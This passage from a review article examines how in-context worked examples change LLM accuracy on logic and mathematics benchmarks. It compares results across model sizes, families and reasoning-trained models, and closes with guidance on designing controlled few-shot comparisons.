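| Logical Deduction | +0.1 | +4.4 | +9.8 |
| FOLIO | +1.7 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| ProofWriter | +0.1 | +2.0 | +3.3 |
| AR-LSAT | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.9 |

The gain grows with size on all four tests. On Logical Deduction, Gemma-3-27B gained 8.3 to 12.3 points, with the largest gain coming with ProofWriter examples. It started at about 78%, compared with about 60% for the 4B model, so its gain is larger both in points and as a share of the remaining errors.

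The smallest model had its worst results with BM25. It lost 19.7 points on Logical Deduction when the examples came from PrOntoQA or FOLIO, and 27.6 points on PrOntoQA when they came from Logical Deduction.

Liu and colleagues say this is because the larger model can recognize reasoning that two tasks share, while surface differences distract the smaller one. They looked at Logical Deduction problems that Gemma-3-27B got wrong without examples and right with them, and concluded that the examples had corrected faulty chains of reasoning. In one case, the model left out an intermediate step until it saw an example with a compatible structure. But they selected only problems that went from wrong to right, so the analysis can't show how often examples made sound reasoning faulty.

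Using arithmetic word problems from GSM8K as examples raised Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on Logical Deduction by 8.3 points with the embedding search and 11.7 with the third method, about as much as deduction examples did. Arithmetic problems can't teach much about ordering objects, so the examples may have changed something more general, such as how thoroughly the model worked or how reliably it finished with a readable answer. The paper doesn't report readable-answer rates, so it's hard to say which.

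### The claimed size threshold

Liu and colleagues propose an "example absorption threshold", a level of capacity above which a model reliably benefits from examples of other tasks and below which the examples are as likely to hurt as to help. They classify models with 3 to 7 billion parameters as unstable and those with 12 to 32 billion as reliable.

Their evidence is mostly about how steadily accuracy rises as the number of examples grows. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if accuracy rises with every added example and −1 if it falls every time. The average correlation was near zero or negative for the small models and positive for the larger ones.

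The link with size is weak, though. Across all the models and pairs of datasets, the correlation between a model's size and the steadiness of its improvement was 0.21. This is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.00015), but it means that size accounts for only about 4% of the variation in steadiness. It also isn't evidence of a threshold, because a smooth upward trend would produce the same correlation.

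A model can gain from examples without improving steadily as more are added. With FOLIO examples, Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on Logical Deduction rose from 77.7% with no examples to 86.0% with one, then was 82.7%, 80.3% and 80.7% with two, three and four. All the few-shot scores were higher than the zero-shot score, but accuracy mostly fell after the first example. This conflicts with the paper's statement that the 27B model kept improving with more examples wherever the transfer was positive.

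Qwen3-32B, the largest Qwen3 model, is a more serious exception. Three GSM8K examples cut its accuracy on Logical Deduction from 88.7% to 64.7%. For Qwen3-4B, which is well below the supposed threshold, the same kind of examples barely changed accuracy (96.3% with none, 96.0% with three). The cause is unclear. One guess is that some of the 32B model's outputs may have hit the length limit before reaching the final line, since it did worse than the 4B model even without examples.

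The baseline for the smallest Gemma model is also questionable. A zero-shot score shouldn't depend on which dataset supplies the examples in the few-shot runs, but subtracting the reported gains from the reported scores gives Gemma-3-4B a zero-shot accuracy on Logical Deduction of about 56% in the PrOntoQA rows, 61% in the FOLIO and ProofWriter rows, and 63% in the GSM8K rows.

That range is wider than many of the gains. In one entry, Gemma-3-4B gains 7.0 points from PrOntoQA examples, but the gain would be only 0.6 against its highest zero-shot score. This variation is too small to explain the losses with BM25. However, those losses nearly disappear with the embedding search (+2.0 points instead of −19.7 for the PrOntoQA examples), so they reflect a poor way of choosing examples as much as the model's small size. Gemma-3-27B's zero-shot score varied by only about one point, which makes its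 gains more reliable.

Finally, the headline scores match the best result from prompts with one to four examples, which inflates every gain. Gemma-3-27B's 8.3-point gain from FOLIO examples came from the one-example prompt, and with four examples the gain would have been 3.0 points.

### Matching examples give two different answers

Someone who wants a model to solve ordering puzzles would normally show it ordering puzzles, not examples from other tasks. The full results in *Reason Analogically* include rows where both the examples and the test puzzles come from Logical Deduction, presumably with no puzzle used as both. The next table compares zero-shot accuracy with accuracy for two such examples, and gives the gain on all three scales.

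| Model | k = 0 | k = 2 | Points | Errors removed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.7 | 51.3 | +9.6 | 16% | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0 | 68.3 | +6.3 | 17% | +0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.7 | 77.7 | −2.0 | −10% | −0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.0 | 86.0 | +3.0 | 18% | +0.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.3 | 63.7 | +2.4 | 6% | +0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.7 | 82.7 | +8.0 | 32% | +0.48 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 77.7 | 88.3 | +10.6 | 48% | +0.77 |

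In the Gemma 3 family, the gain increases with model size by every measure. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model gains the most in points and log-odds, but the share of errors removed is nearly the same for the models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

The scores appear to be based on 300 questions, so a difference of two or three points means little. The model families differed by more than that in how the gain changed with model size, although they were tested on the same benchmark with the same prompts and over a similar range of sizes. Qwen2.5-3B gained almost as many points as Gemma-3-27B, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold above 7 billion parameters.

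Wei, Tay and colleagues' 2022 list of emergent abilities included techniques that helped only above a certain model size. In 2023, Sheng Lu and colleagues argued that many of these abilities were in-context learning. In their view, large models had become better at picking up a task from the prompt, and instruction training let them do so without explicit examples, so the jumps in performance weren't evidence of new reasoning skills.

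That dispute was about base models and early instruction-following models, and it is of limited use for current models. Qwen3-4B solves 96% of the Logical Deduction puzzles with no examples.

### LogiNumSynth: larger models often lose more

The LogiNumSynth results suggest the opposite. Besides plotting detailed curves for six models, Liu and colleagues tested 29 models with zero and three examples. The table shows average accuracy over the four datasets for two Qwen model families. It leaves out the one Qwen3 model that uses only part of its network for each token, because its total size isn't comparable with the others'.

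| Model | k = 0 | k = 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.0 | 3.1 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.1 | 5.3 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9 | 6.7 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.6 | 24.9 | −8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.9 | 42.2 | −19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28.7 | 30.7 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23.7 | 26.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.5 | 52.8 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4 | 49.4 | −5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 48.8 | +0.2 |
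| Qwen3-14B | 59.8 | 52.8 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0 | 79.8 | −3.2 |

The smallest Qwen2.5 models solve almost none of the problems, with or without examples. Their small gains look larger in log-odds than in percentage points. Qwen2.5-1.5B gains 2.2 points, or 44 more correct answers out of 2,000. In log-odds, that is a rise of 0.57, close to the large imaginary model's rise from 85% to 92%.

Qwen2.5-32B is the exception. Without examples, it scored 28.7%, less than half the 14B model's 61.9%. It did slightly better than the 14B model on the dataset with easy logic and easy arithmetic (85.4% vs. 83.6%), but far worse on the one with hard logic and easy arithmetic (4.8% vs. 59.4%).

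A model that does best on the easy problems is unlikely to be that much worse at the harder ones. More likely, something went wrong with its outputs or the scoring, such as answers that stopped too early. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't discuss it. If it's right, we can learn very little from Qwen2.5-32B's gain of 2.0 points, and in the rest of the family, larger models clearly lose more.

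Qwen2.5-14B lost far more accuracy on problems with easy logic and hard arithmetic (68.4% to 24.0%) than on problems with hard logic and easy arithmetic (59.4% to 58.0%). Qwen2.5-7B also lost the most on easy logic with hard arithmetic (33.4% to 15.2%), but it gained 4 points on hard logic with easy arithmetic. The examples seem to have interfered with the calculations more than with the deductions. They may have led the models to skip working they would otherwise have written out, but nobody has tested this.

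Within Qwen3, the two smallest models gained 2.3 points each and the four larger ones lost 3.8 on average. This pattern isn't very stable. In the detailed curves, the size interaction (the difference in gain) between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B is +8.6 points with one example, −3.4 with three and +4.2 with four, so whether the larger model appears to use examples better or worse depends on the number of examples.

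Results for other chat models are mixed. GPT-4o gained 2.3 points, while DeepSeek-V3, with 685 billion parameters, lost 8.7. Three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters each lost about a point or less. None of the 29 models gained more than 2.3 points, so this benchmark mainly shows which models do worse with examples. The results are decent evidence that larger models don't always gain more, but weaker evidence that they gain less on tasks where examples help.

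### Default reasoning

In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) studied defeasible inferences, which new information can overturn. For example, it is reasonable to infer from "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies, but the conclusion no longer holds if Tweety turns out to be a penguin.

They asked 28 models questions about patterns of this kind and let them answer only "yes" or "no". The table covers the four model families with more than one size and 15 patterns on which experts largely agree.

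| Model | No examples | With examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 51.2 | 79.9 | +28.7 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 79.9 | 82.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 78.1 | 77.1 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9 | 76.6 | −10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.1 | 84.6 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.7 | 95.0 | +2.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 86.4 | 94.5 | +8.1 |
| Code Llama 7B | 19.9 | 20.8 | +0.8 |
| Code Llama 13B | 22.9 | 40.4 | +17.4 |
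| Code Llama 34B | 6.5 | 20.3 | +13.8 |

The smallest Llama 2 model gains by far the most from examples in its family, while in Gemma 2 the larger model gains more. In both families, the model with the lowest zero-shot accuracy gains the most, and the differences in gain come almost entirely from zero-shot accuracy. With examples, the three Llama 2 models score between 77% and 83%, and the two Gemma 2 models score within a point of each other.

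The two Llama 3.1 models, by contrast, start within two points of each other, but adding examples lowers the smaller model's accuracy by ten points and barely lowers the larger one's. This is better evidence that size affects how a model responds to examples, because the difference in starting scores is too small to explain the result.

Compression complicates any comparison with the 70B Llama models, which differed from the smaller ones in precision as well as size. Kirkpatrick and Sterken ran the 70B models on a desktop computer at 3 bits per parameter, and the smaller Llama models at 6 bits. Storing parameters less precisely saves memory but can make a model worse.

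Which Code Llama model gains more depends on how the gain is measured. The 13B model gains more than the 34B model in percentage points (17.4 against 13.8) but less in log-odds (0.82 against 1.30). Neither result is strong evidence about reasoning, because both models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, and the examples were probably correcting a tendency to give the wrong word.

Across all 28 models, the gain falls fairly consistently as zero-shot accuracy rises. The 18 models that started above 75% gained 1.6 points on average, and the 10 that started below 60% gained 14.6. Part of this relationship arises because the gain is measured from zero-shot accuracy, so anything that lowers that accuracy, such as a misunderstanding of the question, tends to raise the gain.

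The models may well have misunderstood the question. Some prompts asked whether one could "defeasibly infer" a conclusion, which isn't an everyday phrase, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that examples may have clarified its meaning. They also found that most models didn't separate defeasible inferences from strictly valid ones, and that some may have been answering "yes" by default. "Yes" was the right answer for most patterns, so a model could score well that way without following the argument.

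The gain from examples also differs between two versions of GPT-4o with no obvious difference in size. With examples, the May 2024 version's accuracy rose from 78.2% to 94.5%, while the August version's fell from 89.0% to 88.4%. That difference of about 17 points in the gain is as large as most of the differences between model sizes, though OpenAI doesn't publish the number of parameters in either version.

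### Older and newer models

Cheng and colleagues compare model size with model age most directly, though on mathematics rather than logic. They tested a group of weaker models on GSM8K and MATH with eight worked examples and used their corrected scoring, which made it more likely that any remaining gain came from reasoning.

Worked examples clearly helped Llama-3.2-1B and two older models from 2023, Llama-2-7B and the original Qwen-7B, which gained a lot. They didn't help Llama-3.2-3B or the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B, both of which did best with no examples. If size were what mattered, the gain should have risen or fallen consistently with it, but the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters gained while those with 1.5 billion and 3 billion did not.

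Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models saw so many step-by-step solutions in training that a few more in the prompt add nothing. In their account, older models had seen fewer, so they still needed to see intermediate steps. This explanation fits the results but remains a hypothesis, because the experiment didn't vary the training data.

Strong models might also have gained little because the standard examples were too simple for them. To test this, the researchers replaced the standard solutions with ones written by two much stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, and tried them on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. The new solutions generally worked better than the standard eight examples. They also beat the zero-shot prompt in a few settings, such as Qwen2.5-72B on MATH with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max, but in most settings the zero-shot prompt did about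 as well as the new solutions.

LogiNumSynth shows the same influence of model generation on a task closer to logic. Without examples, Qwen3-1.7B scored 50.5% and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.1%, even though they are nearly the same size. When given three examples, Phi-4-mini-instruct, an ordinary chat model, fell from 27.6% to 10.8%, while Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which has the same number of parameters but extra training in reasoning, stayed at about 44%.

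Worked examples both show the model solved problems and encourage it to write out steps, and the effect of each could depend on model size. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested written reasoning without any examples, on tasks such as sorting news articles and detecting sarcasm. Asking for a chain of thought typically improved the larger models' results by 1% to 3%, while more elaborate methods often failed to help and could make results worse, especially for small models. These aren't logic tasks, and the study doesn't measure the gain from examples. But its results mean that if the gain from worked examples varies with model size, the written steps might be the cause.

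### Do middling models gain most?

Mid-sized models may gain the most from examples, which could explain the results on both sides. Very small models would gain nothing because they can't make use of examples, and strong chat models would gain little because they already solve most problems without them. Whether the gain seems to grow or shrink with size would then depend on which sizes an experiment covers.

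Examples can turn wrong answers into right ones and right ones into wrong ones, and the gain in accuracy is the difference. A very weak model has few right answers to lose, and examples rarely correct its wrong ones. A very strong model has few wrong answers left to correct but many right ones to lose, so it should gain little. This doesn't explain why some strong models become less accurate, which must have an additional cause, such as distraction.

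The ProverQA deduction problems that Qiu and colleagues used offer a fair test because the in-context examples matched the test problems and the scores are averages over five random selections. The gains below come from their scores with the original examples.

| Family | Smaller models → larger models | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | +4.8, +16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | +8.4, +18.0, +15.7, +15.9 |
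| Gemma 4 | 2B, 4B, 31B | +3.6, +8.7, −1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2B, 9B, 27B | −0.8, −1.8, +5.1 |

Gemma 4 fits the explanation well. Its middle model gains the most, and its largest model starts at 87.3% and gains nothing. In Qwen2.5, the gain roughly doubles between 7 and 14 billion parameters and then levels off. Llama 3.1's gains seem to follow the rising half of the same curve. Results from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, the older families, support the claim about size better than any LogiNumSynth result does.

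Starting accuracy doesn't explain the Qwen3.5 results. The 9B model starts at 73.3%, which leaves plenty of room to improve, but its accuracy falls slightly. The 27B model starts at 82.0% and gains 5 points. On LogiNumSynth, the middling Qwen2.5 models lost the most, when starting accuracy would predict the largest gains. Gemma-3-27B was the strongest Gemma model on Logical Deduction but still had room to gain more than ten points.

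The explanation can also fit any result if "middling" means whichever models happened to gain. To test it, a researcher would have to define the middle range by zero-shot accuracy before looking at the gains. The range would have to differ by task, because a model of a given size can be strong on one task and weak on another. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scores 86.9% on default reasoning and 26.3% on LogiNumSynth.

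Parameter count affects the gain largely through what a model can already do. A model that already scores 98% has almost nothing to gain, whatever its size, and examples can't do much for a model that fails at each individual step. Between those extremes, a model's training and how closely the examples match the test questions seem to matter at least as much as size. It's reasonable to expect a 70B model to gain more than an 8B model from the same family on a deduction task that leaves room for improvement, but parameter count is a poor guide when comparing models across families or generations.

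## Models trained to reason before answering

Reasoning training may affect the gain from examples more than any other difference in training. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought with or without worked examples, so the examples help less. Some results suggest that they even lower accuracy.

### What the training replaces

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how one company trained such a model. DeepSeek started from a base model and used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs and a program adjusts its parameters to make the better ones more likely. For each question, the model produced 16 outputs. Each earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. The program then compared each output's reward with those of the whole group:

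advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If each reward is worth 1, and all 16 outputs have the right format but only four have the right answer, those four get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning that led to the right answer more common.

This stage used no worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, learned to write hundreds or thousands of tokens before answering, and it often checked its steps or tried another approach. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek then made R1 with further training, which included some written-out reasoning.

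Reasoning training can teach a model to write out steps and choose a method, which it would otherwise have to learn from worked examples. But even GPT-5 needed examples on *MatheMagic* when the rule was unstated, because training can't teach a rule that someone has just invented.

The training also suggests why examples might lower accuracy. R1-Zero's training prompts contained a single question and no examples, so a few-shot prompt would have been unfamiliar. DeepSeek left human solutions out of the training because it suspected they would limit the methods the model explored. Examples in a prompt could have a similar effect if the model copies a short human solution instead of using its own, longer method.

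*Assessing Readability with LLMs* gives some evidence that reasoning and examples can replace each other, but its task was grading the difficulty of texts, not logic. When models gave a grade immediately, the first example per grade raised the rank correlation with the correct grades by 0.080. When models used a built-in reasoning mode, it added only 0.016. Models without such a mode still got most of the benefit (0.063) when asked to write an analysis before grading.

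The difference is less clear than these figures suggest. On the study's other measures, the gain from the first example was only about 1.3 times as large without reasoning as with it. Only two models had a usable comparison between built-in reasoning and immediate answers. Repeating one reasoning configuration on the same texts, with different hardware and a different limit on input length, changed the correlation by 0.049 without examples and 0.122 with them, so a gain of 0.016 is indistinguishable from zero.

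### What developers advise

DeepSeek found that few-shot prompts lowered R1's results. According to *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek evaluated R1 without examples because it was concerned about how sensitive such models are to their prompts.

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* takes a milder position. It recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few if the output requirements are complex. The examples should match the instructions closely, because discrepancies may produce poor results. The guide also advises against telling a reasoning model to "think step by step", since the model already does so.

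Wang and colleagues cite this last piece of advice as support for DeepSeek's concern, but the advice is about instructions, not worked examples. OpenAI wrote the guide for models such as o3 and o4-mini and now files it under "Legacy APIs", so it may not apply to current models. OpenAI's general guide, *Prompt engineering*, still says that reasoning models and other GPT models may need different prompts.

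### Long reasoning as examples

The losses might occur only because the usual worked examples are too simple for a reasoning model. Wang and colleagues tested this by using R1's own long reasoning as examples. For each test question, they used a search program to find the most similar questions in a public collection of 114,000 solved problems.

The researchers tested three Qwen3 models and two models distilled from R1 (smaller models trained on R1's outputs) on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. Adding examples lowered every model's accuracy on both tests, and adding more lowered it further.

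| Examples | Loss on AIME 2025 | Loss on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6% to 16% | 1% to 5% |
| 3 | up to 35% | 4% to 8% |

These losses are apparently in percentage points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the smaller losses amount to two or three problems, but a loss of 35 points is too large to dismiss. An unfamiliar style can't explain the distilled models' losses, because they were trained on R1's reasoning.

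Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. A model may treat a similar question as the same question and copy steps that don't apply, or it may fail to extract a useful method from the example and apply it. In one problem, people choose from a row of 16 chairs, and no chosen chair may have chosen chairs on both sides. The example listed pairs of neighbours to rule them out. The model should have listed groups of three in the same way, but it banned all neighbouring pairs, which is a much stricter rule.

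Another of Wang and colleagues' cases, a problem about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22, is less convincing. After seeing an example that split the same digits into two groups, the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. This is correct, though Wang and colleagues present it as a misapplied shortcut. The digits add up to 36, and for a number divisible by 11 the two sums must differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must also be even and can't exceed 16, so it is zero. The model may have reached the conclusion for a bad reason, or failed to require an even last digit, but the example didn't lead it to a false statement about the sums.

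These are selected cases, so they don't show how often each kind of mistake occurs. The length of the examples is another possible cause of the losses. R1's reasoning averaged 6,142 tokens per example for AIME and 2,994 for GPQA, and Wang and colleagues capped the input and output together at about 32,000 tokens. Three average AIME examples with their answers take up nearly 21,000 tokens, which leaves roughly 11,000 for the model's own reasoning. That may be too few for a hard competition problem. On GPQA, where the examples were about half as long, the losses were much smaller. Knowing how many outputs ran out of space would help test this explanation.

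### Turning examples into advice

To reduce the harm, Wang and colleagues first tried letting the model reason with an example in the prompt, then removing the example before the model gave its final answer. This did better than the ordinary one-example prompt but worse than using no example. Some of the harm therefore seems to occur while the model is reasoning.

Their main remedy, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), keeps the worked solution away from the final attempt:

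1. The model compares the example question with the new one, without solving either.
2. It reads the example's solution and writes down the methods that should carry over.
3. It solves the new problem using those notes, without seeing the example's solution.

A longer version, I2S+, then has the model suggest, check and make corrections to its reasoning. Both versions call the model several times, so the fair comparison is with another method that uses extra computation, such as majority voting, where the model answers several times and the most common answer is used. Wang and colleagues matched I2S with a vote among three answers and, more roughly, I2S+ with a vote among 32. The table shows accuracy in percent.

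| Model and test | Single answer, no examples | Vote of 3 | I2S | Vote of 32 | I2S+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA | 51.3 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GPQA | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 63.0 |
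| Qwen3-1.7B, GPQA | 39.0 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

I2S beats a single answer every time, but its lead over a vote over three answers is only 1.3 to 2.7 points on AIME and at most 0.2 on GPQA. On AIME, I2S+ scores lower than a vote over 32 answers for all three models, and the 14B model did better by revising its own answer without examples (56.7%) than with I2S (54.0%). I2S clearly avoids the harm of pasting in R1's reasoning, but it's much less clear that the examples improve accuracy beyond what the same computation would achieve without them.

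### Up to 128 worked solutions

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning models. They tested models with up to 128 worked solutions, using mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH and questions about detective stories from DetectiveQA. They report that adding worked solutions often made ordinary chat models, including Llama 3.3 70B, perform worse, while the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved on mathematics.

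The detailed scores for two other reasoning models are less consistent. The table shows accuracy by number of examples.

| Task | Model | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | 66.18 | 65.76 | 65.14 | 73.07 |
| Geometry | GPT-5.2 | 75.99 | 74.74 | 75.37 | 75.78 |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | 86.67 | 87.96 | 86.30 | 90.93 |
| Number theory | GPT-5.2 | 89.63 | 91.11 | 88.56 | 91.48 |
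| DetectiveQA | Qwen3-14B | 75.97 | 74.03 | 70.78 | 72.73 |
| DetectiveQA | GPT-5.2 | 80.52 | 82.47 | 83.77 | 85.71 |

Chung and colleagues describe the Qwen3 models' improvement on mathematics as nearly steady, but all of Qwen3-14B's gain in geometry comes between 64 and 128 examples. GPT-5.2 doesn't improve in geometry. On DetectiveQA, Qwen3-14B's score falls and GPT-5.2's rises, but the scores appear to come from only 154 questions, which would make the loss five questions and the gain eight.

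The number theory result is the most reliable because Chung and colleagues repeated it with a new selection of examples in five random orders. Qwen3-14B's average accuracy rose from 86.3% with 16 examples to 91.2% with 128, and the standard deviation across orders was below one percentage point.

In geometry, Qwen3-14B also wrote 24% fewer reasoning tokens with 128 examples than with 16. Chung and colleagues take this to mean that the model had absorbed the procedures and needed less deliberation. The model might also have been imitating the solutions in the prompt, which are much shorter than a reasoning model's usual output.

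### Does the model use the worked solutions?

Chung and colleagues ran two tests of how reasoning models benefit from in-context examples. In the first, they switched off the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B but kept all 128 examples. Accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points in geometry and number theory. On DetectiveQA, it fell by 2.6 points for the 8B model and did not fall for the 14B model.

They see this as evidence that a model needs to reason in order to benefit from many worked solutions. But switching off reasoning would probably lower accuracy on mathematics with any number of examples. The loss would have to be larger with 128 examples than with 16 to support their interpretation, but they report only the results for 128.

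The second, more informative test kept every example's question and answer but replaced all the worked solutions with the one from the first example, so every example after the first had a solution to a different problem.

| Model | Solutions | 16 examples | 128 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 57.62 | 67.01 | +9.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | All the same | 57.62 | 65.76 | +8.14 |
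| Qwen3-14B | Correct | 66.17 | 73.07 | +6.90 |
| Qwen3-14B | All the same | 67.01 | 70.56 | +3.55 |

When the solutions didn't match, accuracy with 128 examples dropped by only 1.3 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger one, though Chung and colleagues emphasize the drop. The smaller model kept most of its gain and the larger one about half, so much of the benefit came from something other than the procedures in the worked solutions, possibly the questions and answers or just the length of the prompt.

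### Which solutions, and in what order

Choosing examples with questions similar to the test question helped on a classification task, where similar questions usually have the same label. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, the most similar examples consistently did worse than the least similar ones. Two problems can look alike but need different methods. In one case, the test question involved a right-angled triangle with a line drawn from the right angle to the longest side. The example chosen for its similarity was also about right-angled triangles, but its solution relied on 60-degree angles that the test question didn't have.

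Models generally did better when the examples used solutions they had written themselves instead of the dataset's. With 128 examples, Qwen3-14B averaged 94.4% in number theory using its own solutions and 91.2% using the dataset's. In geometry, with 16 examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 35.6% using its own solutions that had reached wrong answers and 23.6% using the dataset's correct ones.

Solutions from a stronger model were not a good substitute for a model's own. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in number theory fell from 86.3% with 16 solutions by Qwen3-14B to 81.2% with 128. With its own solutions, its accuracy rose from 83.6% to 88.5% over the same range.

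Chung and colleagues report that as the number of examples grows, their order matters less on classification but more on reasoning tasks. The results of their repeated tests mostly support this. The standard deviation between orders rose from 0.8 to 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B in number theory between 16 and 128 examples, and from 3.6 to 6.3 for Llama-3.1-8B in geometry between 16 and 90. For Qwen3-14B, it stayed below one point.

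They also devised a way to order examples so that the subject changes gradually. A program represents each example as a point in an embedding space and looks for a path through the points with few sharp turns. With the same 16 geometry examples, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% in a smooth order and 72.7% in an order with deliberately sharp turns. With 128 examples, the scores were 75.1% and 74.5%, so the effect of order almost disappeared in this test.

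### Whether the two papers conflict

*From Harm to Help* seems to show that in-context examples hurt reasoning models, while *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* seems to show that they help. Both papers tested Qwen3-8B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the different results, but the experiments had little else in common.

| | Wang and colleagues | Chung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | R1's full reasoning | Mostly the datasets' own short solutions |
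| Choice of examples | Most similar questions | Usually the same set for every question |
| Number of examples | 1 to 3 | 16 to 128 |
| Baseline | No examples | 16 examples |
| Tests | AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond | GSM8K, MATH, DetectiveQA |

Chung and colleagues' scores start at 16 examples, so they can't show that 128 examples are better than none. A model that scored 75% with no examples, 66% with 16 and 73% with 128 would fit both papers. Such a curve is quite possible, because Cheng and colleagues found that a zero-shot prompt was hard to beat on MATH, although they tested ordinary chat models.

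The type of example probably also matters. Chung and colleagues limited prompts for Qwen models to about 131,000 tokens, which can hold 128 solutions only if they average about 1,000 tokens or fewer. R1's solutions for AIME were about six times as long. Wang and colleagues also chose examples by the similarity of their questions, which Chung and colleagues found works poorly for reasoning tasks. Both groups think the likely reason is that a similar-looking problem can suggest the wrong procedure.

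Together, the results are good evidence against giving a reasoning model a few long solutions to similar-looking problems. They don't settle whether a large set of short solutions is better than no examples.

### Reasoning models on logic problems

Examples seem to make little difference to reasoning models' accuracy on logic problems. Liu and colleagues tested several of these models on LogiNumSynth with zero and with three examples. The table includes two ordinary chat models for comparison: DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model as R1, and Phi-4, which is the same size as Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

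| Model | Average of four datasets | Hard logic, hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.60 → 95.65 | 92.6 → 92.8 |
| GPT5-mini | 96.35 → 96.85 | 94.4 → 94.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 84.00 → 84.10 | 65.4 → 65.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.40 → 77.75 | 68.0 → 52.4 |
| Phi-4 | 55.75 → 52.90 | 20.8 → 10.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT5-mini could have gained no more than about 4 points on average, so their flat results are weak evidence about whether examples could help them. Three examples did not hurt either model's accuracy, even though R1's could have fallen a long way.

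Phi-4-reasoning-plus is a better test because it got a third of the hardest problems wrong. Its accuracy on them stayed between 65.2% and 65.6% with zero to five examples, while ordinary Phi-4 ranged from 10.4% to 21.8%. The reasoning model's best and worst scores differed by only two problems out of 500, which is surprisingly little given that the outputs involved some randomness. Its score for its reasoning steps varied more, by 3 points on one of the easier datasets, so it wasn't just repeating the same outputs.

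Not every reasoning model follows this pattern. A closely related model, Phi-4-reasoning, scored only about 12% with or without examples, which suggests that its outputs were cut short or unreadable. Qwen3-14B lost 7 points with three examples, but Liu and colleagues don't state whether its optional reasoning mode was on.

On other logic tests, examples lowered R1's accuracy on the football shootouts in *Absurd World* but raised it on two of Zhou and colleagues' four benchmarks, so DeepSeek's warning about few-shot prompts doesn't hold for every logic task.

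Harder problems would give the strongest models more room to improve. Liu and colleagues made 400 problems that take 7 to 10 steps, with more conditions in each rule. R1 solved 38.5% of them and GPT5-mini solved 54.75%, but they ran this test only without examples.

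## How to run a controlled comparison

Many of the experiments described so far changed more than one thing at once. Some few-shot prompts had fuller instructions than the zero-shot prompts, and some of the larger models were years newer than the smaller ones. A controlled comparison changes only the number of examples and the size of the model, which leaves chance as the only other explanation for a difference in accuracy.

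### Choosing the questions and examples

Researchers should first choose a fixed set of test questions, then give every model all of them at every value of k. *Absurd World* used only the harder questions in its few-shot test, which exaggerated the loss from examples. Requests that fail for technical reasons should be repeated, not scored as wrong answers.

The in-context examples should come from a pool separate from the test questions, normally the benchmark's training set. If a test question is also among the examples, the model can copy the answer. Near-copies are a risk too, because programs generate many logic problems from templates, and two problems with different nouns may have the same structure and answer. All versions of a problem should therefore go in either the example pool or the test set, not both.

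A controlled comparison uses nested example sets, so that the 3-shot set contains the 1-shot set. Otherwise, going from three examples to four can replace every example in the prompt, and the effect of a poor set of four can be mistaken for an effect of the number. Adding each new example in front of the existing ones also helps, because the example nearest the test question stays the same, which keeps recency bias roughly constant.

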